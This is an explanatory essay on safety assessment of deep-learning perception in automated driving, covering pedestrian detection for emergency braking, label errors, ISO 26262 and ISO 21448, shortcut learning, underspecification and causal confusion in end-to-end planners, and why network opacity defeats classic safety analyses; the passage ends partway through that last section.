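# Opacity and label errors in deep-learning perception for automated driving

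## What does a perception network do, and what must be shown before it is called safe?

In automated driving, software does some or all of the driving, and it needs a description of the road before it can steer or brake. Deep neural networks now commonly supply that description. Such a network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A *perception network* takes in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and lists what surrounds the vehicle, such as pedestrians, lorries and the edges of the lane.

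Engineers find it hard to assess whether these networks are safe. The networks learn correlations from their examples, and those correlations may not be causal. Their calculations do not break down into reasons a person could check, a problem called *opacity*. Training and testing also depend on *labels*, the recorded answers that accompany the data, and some labels are wrong.

A simple system shows where these problems arise. It has a camera behind the windscreen, a network that finds pedestrians in the camera's images, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Millions of cars have a similar system. In May 2024 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a rule requiring new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph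 (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

### From pixels to braking

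A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the network about 6.2 million numbers as input. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its *weights*, adds them up and passes the sums through a non-linear function. The last layer produces many candidate boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Further software discards the low-scoring boxes and merges overlapping ones, since several often land on the same person. The result might be a single box with the class "pedestrian" and a score of 0.83.

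A tracking program then links this box to boxes from earlier images and estimates where the person is heading, often with help from radar. If the paths of the car and pedestrian cross and the driver does nothing, the system brakes. It must act quickly, because at 40 km/h the car covers 11 metres a second and needs just under 8 metres to stop with hard braking (8 m/s²).

Missing a pedestrian in a single image matters little. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, the Bosch engineers Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out that a tracker can bridge the gap, because pedestrians do not vanish within a few milliseconds. Missing a pedestrian in several consecutive images is far more serious.

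### Training and testing

Nobody can write down a rule that covers every appearance of a pedestrian, in every coat and posture and half hidden behind every kind of parked car. Developers therefore collect a dataset of $N$ pairs, each with an image $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and let an algorithm search for weights $\theta$ that make a *loss* as small as possible. In its standard form the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

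where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded answer. If the label is "pedestrian" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. The algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of images, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over. Detectors have a further term in the loss for the position of the box. The whole procedure bears the name *supervised training*, because the labels supply the right answers. The formula contains no term for what was really on the street: $y_i$ is whatever the annotator recorded.

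The standard loss also counts every example alike. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), a second Bosch group that shares two members with the first, contrast this with safety engineering. Safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs by how bad the outcome would be. Mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, and the standard loss ignores the difference. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight or add more of them to the dataset, though extra examples of one kind may change performance on the others.

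A network can fit its training images closely and still fail on new ones, so developers hold part of the data back. The *training set* determines the weights, the *validation set* guides choices such as when to stop training, and the *test set* provides the final score. That score is meaningful only if the test images are independent of the others. Driving data make this difficult because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical and test cars pass through the same streets repeatedly. Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, addresses this by assigning each city to only one set. Developers who keep changing the network until the test score satisfies them also gradually fit it to the test set.

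Even a clean test set measures performance only under the conditions it samples. A driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, including weather, places, times of day, road types and traffic. Abrecht and colleagues consider any such description coarse. Engineers can specify "urban intersection, night, rain", but they cannot list every pattern of pixels the network might receive at a rainy intersection at night.

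### What a good average can hide

Evaluation software scores the detector by comparing its boxes with the test set's labels, which serve as the *ground truth*. The usual measure of agreement is *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. With the common threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as found. If the box is 20 pixels off, the value drops to 0.33, and the software records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

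*Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that match a label. *Recall* is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and the *miss rate* is one minus recall. All three depend on the cut-off, the minimum score at which the software accepts a box. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more people but produces more false boxes, and in AEB a false box can trigger hard braking on an empty road. *Average precision* (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over all cut-offs and usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision is AP averaged over object classes.

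A hypothetical example shows what such figures can hide. Two detectors are tested on 1,000 labelled pedestrians, 50 of whom are walking in the dark with reflective strips on their clothes.

| Pedestrians in the test set | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 950 in daylight or under street lights | 19 (2%) | 57 (6%) |
| 50 in the dark with reflective strips | 45 (90%) | 7 (14%) |
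| All 1,000 | 64 (6.4%) | 64 (6.4%) |

Detectors A and B have the same overall miss rate, but A misses almost everyone in one group. A even looks better than B when most of the testing is done by day.

Crash statistics for real cars follow the same pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, reported in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) that cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. On unlit roads at night, its researchers found no difference. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025).

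Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car travels at 30 km/h and its detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres ahead. The car is a minute away from that person, but the usual metrics count the miss the same as one directly in front of the car. Abrecht and colleagues therefore ask for metrics that weight objects by their relevance to the driving task, and for separate scores on *slices* of the test data, such as pedestrians at night. Separate scores would expose detector A if the testers had thought of reflective strips and collected enough images of them.

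### Wrong without a fault

Car makers had a safety standard for electronics well before cars on the road used neural networks. That standard, ISO 26262, deals with *functional safety*. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (International Organization for Standardization, ISO, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The rating leads to one of four integrity levels, A to D, which determines how strict the measures against hardware failures and design errors must be.

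A pedestrian detector can fail to output a box for a person on the crossing even when the camera delivers a clean image, the memory holds every weight exactly as training left it, the processor makes no arithmetic error and the program does not crash. Such a miss is not a malfunction. ISO (2018), part 4 of the series, explicitly excludes how well a system performs when it works as built. It "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems).

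ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A *functional insufficiency* is either a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. The standard's introduction names machine learning as a technology where this problem is relevant, and its scope includes emergency intervention systems such as AEB and driving automation levels 1 to 5.

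ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies, such as a network's failure to detect people, can be read as design errors, which ISO 26262 covers. It addresses them separately in ISO 21448 because they call for different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and guards against deviations from it. Under ISO 21448, the function itself may be unsafe, and the remedy may be a better sensor, a restriction on where the system operates or a handover to the driver.

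In practice, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both cover sensor problems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a firmware crash or a photodetector that has lost sensitivity mainly to ISO 26262, and light scattered by airborne particles to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the division because keeping two sets of analyses consistent takes extra work. It also objects that, from automation level 3 upwards, ISO 21448 suggests breaking an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into performance targets for its components but is vague about how to do so. The second objection is harder to answer for a perception network, because no agreed calculation converts a tolerable number of accidents per million kilometres into a tolerable miss rate, let alone a miss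 rate for people in reflective clothing.

### From reflective strips to a collision

ISO 21448 describes how a fault-free system can cause harm through a chain of events. A functional insufficiency lies dormant in an element of the system until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in the scene, activates it. The element then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an *output insufficiency*. This can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who is in the vehicle's path and whether somebody regains control in time.

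Kidd and Spivey report a triggering condition for the pedestrian detector. They drove three small SUVs from model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing at night, 167 times, and varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. One outfit was black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 never slowed down for the dummy in this outfit, at any level of street lighting. Under the strongest lighting, the same two cars did brake for a dummy in plain black, and reduced their speed by an average of 39% and 84% respectively. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one.

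In the Honda's case, the insufficiency might be a detector that responds to a complete human outline and fails when bright strips break the outline up. The triggering condition is the strips in the headlights, the wrong output is the absence of a pedestrian box over many images, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on without braking. Only the strips and the failure to brake were observed. Kidd and Spivey suggest the broken outline as a possibility and say that the cause is unclear. They tested whole cars, two of which combined camera and radar, so the failure could also lie in the camera hardware or in the logic that merges the sensors. They tested only three models, with at most three trials per condition, which is too few to show how common the weakness is. The Subaru's results do make it hard to argue that the task was impossible.

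IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that the Honda CR-V also held an "advanced" rating for pedestrian braking at night. The dummies in the standard test behind that rating wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suspect that uniform dummies encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for them.

A wrong output is not always dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign requiring a stop for a different sign that also requires one. Other errors can be hazardous. ISO's example of a triggering condition is anything that makes an AEB system mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake hard on a motorway.

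Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer must show that the remaining risk from all such chains is acceptable. The manufacturer sets an *acceptance criterion*, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which it may derive from traffic statistics. It then sets a *validation target*, such as a given number of test hours without hazardous behaviour, to support the argument that the system meets the criterion. Engineers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, modify the system where the risk is too high, and test it in known hazardous scenarios. They must also estimate the risk from unknown scenarios and monitor the vehicles after sale. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), may change, as it has had ISO's stage code for revision since October 2025.

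### The Bosch lists of safety concerns

The chain begins with an insufficiency but does not include its cause. The same missing box can have different causes, which need different remedies. More night images may help a detector that has seen too few people in the dark, but they will not fix a test set that shares its streets with the training set. Willers and colleagues therefore listed nine *safety concerns*, underlying problems of deep learning that either create insufficiencies or make safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues revised the list to fourteen by keeping six concerns unchanged, broadening three into six and adding two. The list has contributed to the wider debate on standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

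Two of the original nine bear directly on opacity and label errors, and both remain in the revision. *Incomprehensibility* means that engineers cannot follow how the network gets from an image to its output. The network forms its own features during training, most of them counterintuitive, and combines them through many non-linear steps. This makes it hard to apply established methods such as fault tree analysis, in which an engineer works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. *Insufficient labelling quality* can build systematic errors into the network during training, and during testing it can make the network look better or worse than it is. Abrecht and colleagues think perfect labelling is unattainable, partly because people write the labelling instructions and have to decide what should count.

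The other twelve concerns are limits on specifying the ODD, gaps in the data that should cover it, changes in the world over time, leakage between datasets, bias in the data, mismatch between development data and the field, side effects of modelling choices, unreliable uncertainty estimates, brittleness to small input changes, divergence between intention, specification and implementation, evaluation that ignores safety relevance, and unknown predictions in rare cases.

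The lists do not rank the concerns, but incomprehensibility and poor labels make each other worse. Abrecht and colleagues observe that engineers cannot inspect the network's reasoning, so they must rely largely on statistical tests of a black box. Those tests compare the network's predicted boxes with labels. If the labels are wrong, engineers cannot discover the error by examining the network's reasoning. There is also no agreed point at which the work is done. Willers and colleagues proposed remedies for all nine concerns but left open when any of them would be sufficient.

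## Does the network learn what a pedestrian is, or what usually accompanies one?

The standard loss falls whenever a network gives more probability to the recorded label, whatever in the image led to that answer, so training makes use of any cue that lowers the average loss. Legs and a head predict the label "pedestrian", but so do zebra stripes and pushchairs, because the people in the training images are often near them. Researchers call a cue a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label true.

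### The same person in two places

With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network's probability matches the share of pedestrians among all examples that look alike. The surroundings are part of how an example looks. Bayes' rule separates the two contributions, on the simplifying assumption that people and other objects look the same wherever they are:

$$\frac{P(\text{pedestrian}\mid a,c)}{P(\text{other}\mid a,c)}=\frac{P(a\mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(a\mid \text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{pedestrian}\mid c)}{P(\text{other}\mid c)}$$

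Here $a$ is the object's appearance and $c$ is its context. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the object itself.

Suppose that pedestrians produce a dim upright shape at night 20 times as often as posts, shadows and other candidates do, and that the prior odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 2 at a crossing and 1 to 100 in mid-road.

| Place | Prior odds | Odds after seeing the shape | Probability | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
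|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a crossing | 1 to 2 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | found |
| In mid-road | 1 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 0.17 | missed |

The detector finds the person at the crossing but misses the same person, in the same coat and the same light, in mid-road. Only one in six such shapes in mid-road is a person (a probability of 0.17), so the detector makes the fewest errors by treating them all as background. More training data of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise.

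Context matters most when the view is poor. In daylight, a clear view might favour "pedestrian" by 10,000 to 1, and the probability that an object in mid-road is a pedestrian would then be 0.99. Darkness, distance and parked cars weaken the evidence from the object itself, so the decision depends more on its surroundings.

### Taking the cars out of the picture

The example shows what training rewards, but finding out whether real networks behave this way takes an experiment. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) reports an early measurement, made by editing photographs. The experiment used UperNet, a network for *semantic segmentation*, which means assigning a class to every pixel. UperNet had been trained on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 140 classes.

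Their method removes one object at a time. To remove a car, for example, they cut out the pixels inside its labelled outline, and a second network fills the hole with plausible background. The segmentation network then processes both the original and the edited image. For each remaining class, the experimenters measure how much the edit changes the overlap between prediction and label, and count the images where the change exceeds a set amount. A network that recognises a road by its surface should label it nearly the same way with and without the car.

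Removing cars changed the segmentation of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one example, after the car was removed, the network marked a sidewalk where there was none. Some dependencies were harmless. When a plant was removed from its pot, the network often labelled the pot as a rubbish bin, which is an understandable mistake.

The patched area itself may confuse the network. Shetty and colleagues reply that a general disturbance from the patches should have shown up after every removal, whereas each class reacted only to the removal of a few particular objects. They also compared unedited photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without. The overlap for sidewalk was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without, and for road it was 0.86 and 0.68. This comparison avoids the patches, but a street without cars may be a country lane or a park path and harder to segment for other reasons.

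The same team tested image classifiers, which only have to decide whether an object is present. Their classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. In more than 90% of cases, however, it gave a higher score to an image with the mouse removed than to an image with the mouse still there but some other object removed. A classifier could therefore do well on the test while depending almost entirely on the desk around the mouse.

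As a remedy, Shetty and colleagues added edited images to the training data (*augmentation*), so that the network saw roads without their usual cars. They also penalised it for predicting the removed object where it had been. After this training, removals affected road in 9% of cases and sidewalk in 14%. The overlap for sidewalk rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on real images without cars, but fell from 0.67 to 0.65 on images with cars. Choosing which objects to remove at random made the network worse overall, because the program often picked beds, sofas and mountains that the second network could not paint over convincingly.

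The remedy more than halved the network's sensitivity to editing for the road class, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap on real sidewalks. Either much of the network's dependence on context remained, or much of the gap came from harder scenes.

### Current detectors on unfamiliar backgrounds

UperNet is an old network, and newer ones might not have the same problem. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment on current detectors. They tested five detectors, from Faster R-CNN (2015) to the recent RF-DETR, D-FINE and YOLO26. They kept each object unchanged, replaced its background with another photograph, and counted the objects the detectors missed. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the results do not carry over directly to driving.

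On the new backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. For the three recent models, the increase was 152% to 184%. False detections went down, which partly hid the increase in misses. YOLO26 kept about 93% of its average precision even though its misses rose by 159%.

Zlotnikov and colleagues then found that the detector usually missed an object because it had produced no well-placed candidate box, not because the box scored just under the cut-off. On the least familiar backgrounds, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the cut-off recovered only some of the missed objects.

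Pasting objects into photographs can leave visible seams, so the team repeated the analysis on unedited images. They sorted about 36,000 objects by how often that type of object and that type of scene occur together. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least familiar fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most familiar fifth than in the middle, which the simple Bayesian picture does not predict. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in typical scenes a detector relies on objects having a particular size, position and lighting, and fails when an object only partly fits. Familiar scenes may also be more crowded, which would make detection harder even if the detector used no shortcut.

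The evidence from driving data is less direct. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons, a set of street images, miss people with different parts of the body hidden. The difference in miss rate averaged 21.1 percentage points for hidden hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for arms and shoulders, and 4.7 for the head. Detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together than in mid-stride. Legs are part of the pedestrian, not context, but someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car is still a pedestrian. The comparison cannot fully separate dependence on legs from loss of visible area, because hiding someone from the hips down removes far more of the body than hiding the nose.

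A network that relies on a shortcut can also outline an object correctly but give it the wrong class. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained segmentation networks on pictures of land birds and water birds, controlling how often each kind appeared on its usual background. With no link between bird and background, one network labelled 5.7% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird. When 95% of the training birds were on their usual background, that share rose to 12.6%, while the share of bird pixels labelled as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. In traffic, such an error would produce a box in the right place with the wrong class, and any forecast of the object's movement would start from that class.

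Augmentation also helps current detectors, within limits. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO with about 11,000 edited images, roughly 9% of the training set. On ordinary photographs, misses fell by 9% to 21%, depending on the type of edit, and average precision rose slightly. The detector also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, and any false ones would matter for automatic emergency braking. Achara and colleagues mixed up the backgrounds during training, but this lowered their network's share of wrong-bird pixels only from 12.6% to 11.7%. A method that gives extra weight to the worst-performing group had the same result.

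One reason may be that a program has to locate an object's edges before it can change the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test on synthetic images of saloons, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, with each type tied to certain settings, such as city streets or open country. Most standard remedies failed almost completely. The older method that did well needed exact outlines of the vehicles. The paper's new method instead uses a small learned detector to find the object, and it reached similar accuracy.

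### Equal scores, different failures

In the night-time example, context improves the average score, so the best-scoring network has to use it. Often, though, the image alone would be enough to recognise the object, and a network could score equally well with or without relying on context. Developers then cannot tell from the test score whether their network relies on it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the *random seed*, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Underspecification can be tested for because it makes networks from the same procedure fail in different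 ways, whereas a problem only in the data would make them all fail in the same way.

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost equally well on the ordinary test set, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The team then degraded the test images.

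| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies differed about twenty times as much on coarsely pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the degraded ones. Even on the ordinary test set, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images on average, so copies with equal accuracy could still make different errors. A much larger classifier, trained on far more data, showed the same pattern.

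D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on the camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a new type. A car maker could see the same effect if it changed its camera supplier.

Underspecification can occur even without chance differences between random seeds. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes several networks deliberately trained to use different features when answering questions about pictures. Three of them relied on different visual clues but gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data.

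Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation, across many models and datasets, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. If that correlation were exact, developers could learn most of what they need from the ordinary test score. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts such as new hospitals or new regions, also points to a milder problem. Scores from repeated training runs varied by 2.6 percentage points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two datasets whose shifted scores are based on small groups. *WILDS* suggests that this milder result may come from training on several environments and using data from another to help choose between models.

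These findings are compatible. When models vary widely in accuracy, the more accurate ones tend to do better everywhere, but models with the same accuracy can still differ greatly under particular conditions. The *WILDS* result gives a car maker reason to train in many cities and to select networks by their performance in a city left out of the training. The D'Amour result is a reason to repeat the difficult tests after every retraining, because a new version with the same overall miss rate may miss different people, as the hypothetical detectors A and B did.

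### Planners that imitate drivers

Some driving systems use an *end-to-end planner*, which is one network, or several trained together, that turns camera images into a path for the car to follow. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving. This creates another way for it to learn shortcuts, because the recording shows what the driver did but not why. *Causal confusion* occurs when a planner treats something that merely accompanies an action as the reason for it. In a well-known case, a network trained by imitation used the brake-indicator light as its cue to brake, although the light comes on because the driver brakes.

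In *CADET* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues at the car maker Geely audited a finished planner for such errors. They ran SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. SparseDrive represents each road user it detects by a vector of numbers. They set one vector at a time to zero, reran the planning stage and measured how far the planned path moved.

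A large change does not reveal whether the object *ought* to matter. For that, the auditors gave every object a plausibility score from its position and movement:

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ measures how much the object's present or predicted position overlaps with the car's path, $\tau$ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and $\omega$ gives more weight to vulnerable road users. Because the score comes from geometry, a coincidence in the training data cannot raise it. An object that strongly influences the path but has a score near zero is a suspected shortcut.

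Across 4,016 road users, those with a high plausibility score had on average 9.5 times as much influence as those with a low score (0.046 against 0.005), so SparseDrive responds mainly to objects that could affect the car. But Guo and colleagues also picked out the most influential low-scoring object in each frame, and the influence of these objects averaged 0.048. They conclude that in some frames the planner depends on an irrelevant object as much as on a relevant one.

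That conclusion needs some caution. Each frame had about 50 road users, most with low scores, and the largest of some 40 values will usually be far above their average. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential relevant one. The scoring rule is also questionable. It rates a pedestrian standing at the kerb as nearly irrelevant because that person is outside the car's path and not moving, but a careful driver might well slow down.

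Guo and colleagues tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with deliberate flaws so that the right answer was known. The planner braked for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The audit found 89% of these false dependencies, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real cases. Using influence alone found slightly more, but only 34% of the objects flagged were real cases. The test shows that the audit can find shortcuts like the ones planted, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss dependence spread thinly over many objects.

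They then masked the suspect objects in SparseDrive and let it plan again. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues take the small change as evidence that this distance, the usual measure of a planner's quality, cannot detect shortcuts. Earlier research supports them, having found that the measure barely changes even when a planner receives no camera data. But the slight worsening could equally mean that the masked objects carried useful information. Only a test in which the car acts on its plan and the result affects what happens next could show which explanation is right, and the team leaves that to future work.

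### Correcting for context during training

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent causal confusion during training. One of their examples is a planner that learns to slow down at intersections because other cars often brake there. It may then slow down at empty intersections and react sluggishly when a car ahead brakes elsewhere.

Their remedy builds on *backdoor adjustment*, a formula from the statistics of cause and effect. For a planned action $Y$, an observed scene $S$ and a context $Z$ that influences both, it gives

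$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting $S$ from outside, as in an experiment. The formula weights each context by how often it occurs overall, whereas ordinary training weights it by how often it occurs together with $S$.

Suppose the car ahead brakes in 20% of all recorded moments. Of the moments with braking, 80% are at intersections, compared with 5% of the moments without it, so intersections make up 20% of the recording. At intersections, human drivers slow down 90% of the time if the car ahead brakes and 50% if it does not. On open road, the figures are 50% and 10%. Braking ahead therefore adds 40 percentage points in either place. Comparing all moments with and without braking ahead gives 82% against 12%, but this 70-point difference includes part of the effect of intersections. With the formula, the figures become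 58% and 18%, which gives the correct difference of 40 points.

The calculation works because the example specifies the context and its frequency. A planner that receives only camera images has neither. Tang and colleagues construct substitute contexts by running an existing planner, VAD, over the training data and sorting its internal vectors into 19 clusters: 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the motion of other road users. Added modules then estimate which part of each vector the clusters could predict and subtract it. The clusters may not correspond to the contexts that cause the confusion, since they come from a planner trained on the same biased recordings.

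On nuScenes, the average distance from the human driver's path was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for the small version of VAD, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, which are rare in the data, the distance was 0.69 metres, compared with 1.07. These are real improvements, but they were assessed with the measure that Guo and colleagues think cannot detect causal dependence.

A more telling test changes the planner's input for the car's own speed. A planner can do well on recordings by continuing whatever the car was doing, without using information about the road. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input to zero, VAD's error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 4.80, about ninefold in both cases. With the speed set to an absurd 100 metres per second, CausalVAD's error was much smaller, at 6.01 metres compared with VAD's 18.31. Some dependence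 on speed is appropriate, because a planner cannot predict where a car will be in three seconds without it. CausalVAD's training seems to have weakened the shortcut without removing it.

Tang and colleagues also used Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner's decisions move the car and change what it encounters next. CausalVAD successfully completed 19.4% of the routes, compared with 14.2% for the small version of VAD and 48.6% for DriveMoE, a planner without this causal correction. So far, causal adjustment has contributed less to success in the simulator than other design choices, though it may still be useful in a stronger planner.

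### When context is fair evidence

Using context can also improve recognition. Shetty and colleagues point out that people recognise objects faster with the help of their surroundings, especially in blurred images. Expecting pedestrians at a crossing also makes someone a better driver. In the night-time example, the detector finds the person at the crossing only because it uses context. If it used the same prior odds everywhere, say 1 to 30, the dim shape would get a probability of 0.40, and the detector would miss that person too. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes the same trade-off in aerial pictures, where a building's neighbours usually share its condition, so context "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions".

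On the road, the exceptions are people in unexpected places, where a vehicle is likely to be travelling faster than it would near a crossing. In 2018, an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

Relying on context becomes unsafe when pedestrians' habits differ from those in the training data. Suppose the car moves to a city where people often cross in mid-road, so the prior odds of a pedestrian there are 1 to 10. The correct probability for the dim shape is now 0.67, but the network still gives 0.17. A description of the operational design domain that lists weather, lighting and road types would not show this difference.

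The cut-off may also be wrong even when the habits are the same. A cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed person and a false alarm as equally bad. At a probability of 0.17, slowing down is the better choice if missing a person is more than five times as bad as slowing for nothing, and hardly anyone would deny that it is. A system could therefore use context safely if the 0.17 was accurate and the system passed it on to the planner instead of discarding the box.

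Such a system works only if the detector produces a box to pass on. In the experiments of Zlotnikov and colleagues, the detector often produced no well-placed candidate box when the background was unfamiliar, and lowering the cut-off does not help in that case. Developers can test their own detector for this failure by filming the same people in the same light at crossings and in mid-road, then comparing the candidate boxes as well as the final ones. Edited images are a cheaper substitute. Either method shows what changes the output, whereas saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that seem to matter) and written reasoning only offer an explanation of it.

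## Why can engineers not read the reasons for an error, and how far do explanation methods help?

The engineers who build a perception network can inspect every step of the computation that produces its output. Suppose a test car's detector produces no box for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. The engineers can load the recorded image, run the network again and print every weight and every *activation*, the number that each unit in the network outputs for that image. They might find that unit 212 in layer 30 had the value 2.7, and they could recompute it by hand from the outputs of layer 29.

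Engineers still cannot say what went wrong, because they cannot translate the values of the network's units into the terms they use to think about the road. Their requirement is written in terms of pedestrians, darkness and a distance of 40 metres. Unit 212 may respond to trouser legs, fence posts and the edges of lorries, and a single leg may also slightly raise the values of several hundred other units. Nobody can tell whether unit 212's value of 2.7 was too low, or what it should have been.

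Willers and colleagues point out that people look for a network's weaknesses by thinking about lighting, the position of objects and the behaviour of road users, whereas the network works on pixel values. It divides the space of possible images into regions with different outputs, and most of these regions correspond to nothing a person could name. Exhaustive analysis is not feasible either, according to Abrecht and colleagues, because there are too many possible functions from an image to a full labelling of its pixels.

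### One missed pedestrian, four safety methods

A code reviewer checking a detector made of hand-written rules might find a line that discards any shape less than twice as tall as it is wide, and object that it would miss people who are crouching. The program that runs a neural network has no such line, and with different weights the same program could look for tumours in X-rays. A reviewer can confirm that the program does the arithmetic correctly, but the network can miss a pedestrian even when the arithmetic is correct.

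Requirement tracing links each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. Its main use is to show what needs retesting after a change. A requirement such as "detect pedestrians in reflective clothing" can be linked to a test, but the only part of the design it can be linked to is the whole network, and the same is true of every other requirement. The links therefore cannot narrow down what to retest after the network is retrained, because retraining may affect how well it meets any of them.

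In a fault tree for a collision with a pedestrian, either the brakes failed or they received no command. The command could be missing because the camera was dead, the tracker dropped the pedestrian, or the network produced no bounding box. Engineers can trace a dead camera to a connector or chip with a known failure rate, but the analysis stops at the missing box because they can't break the network's error down into smaller faults with separate causes and probabilities.

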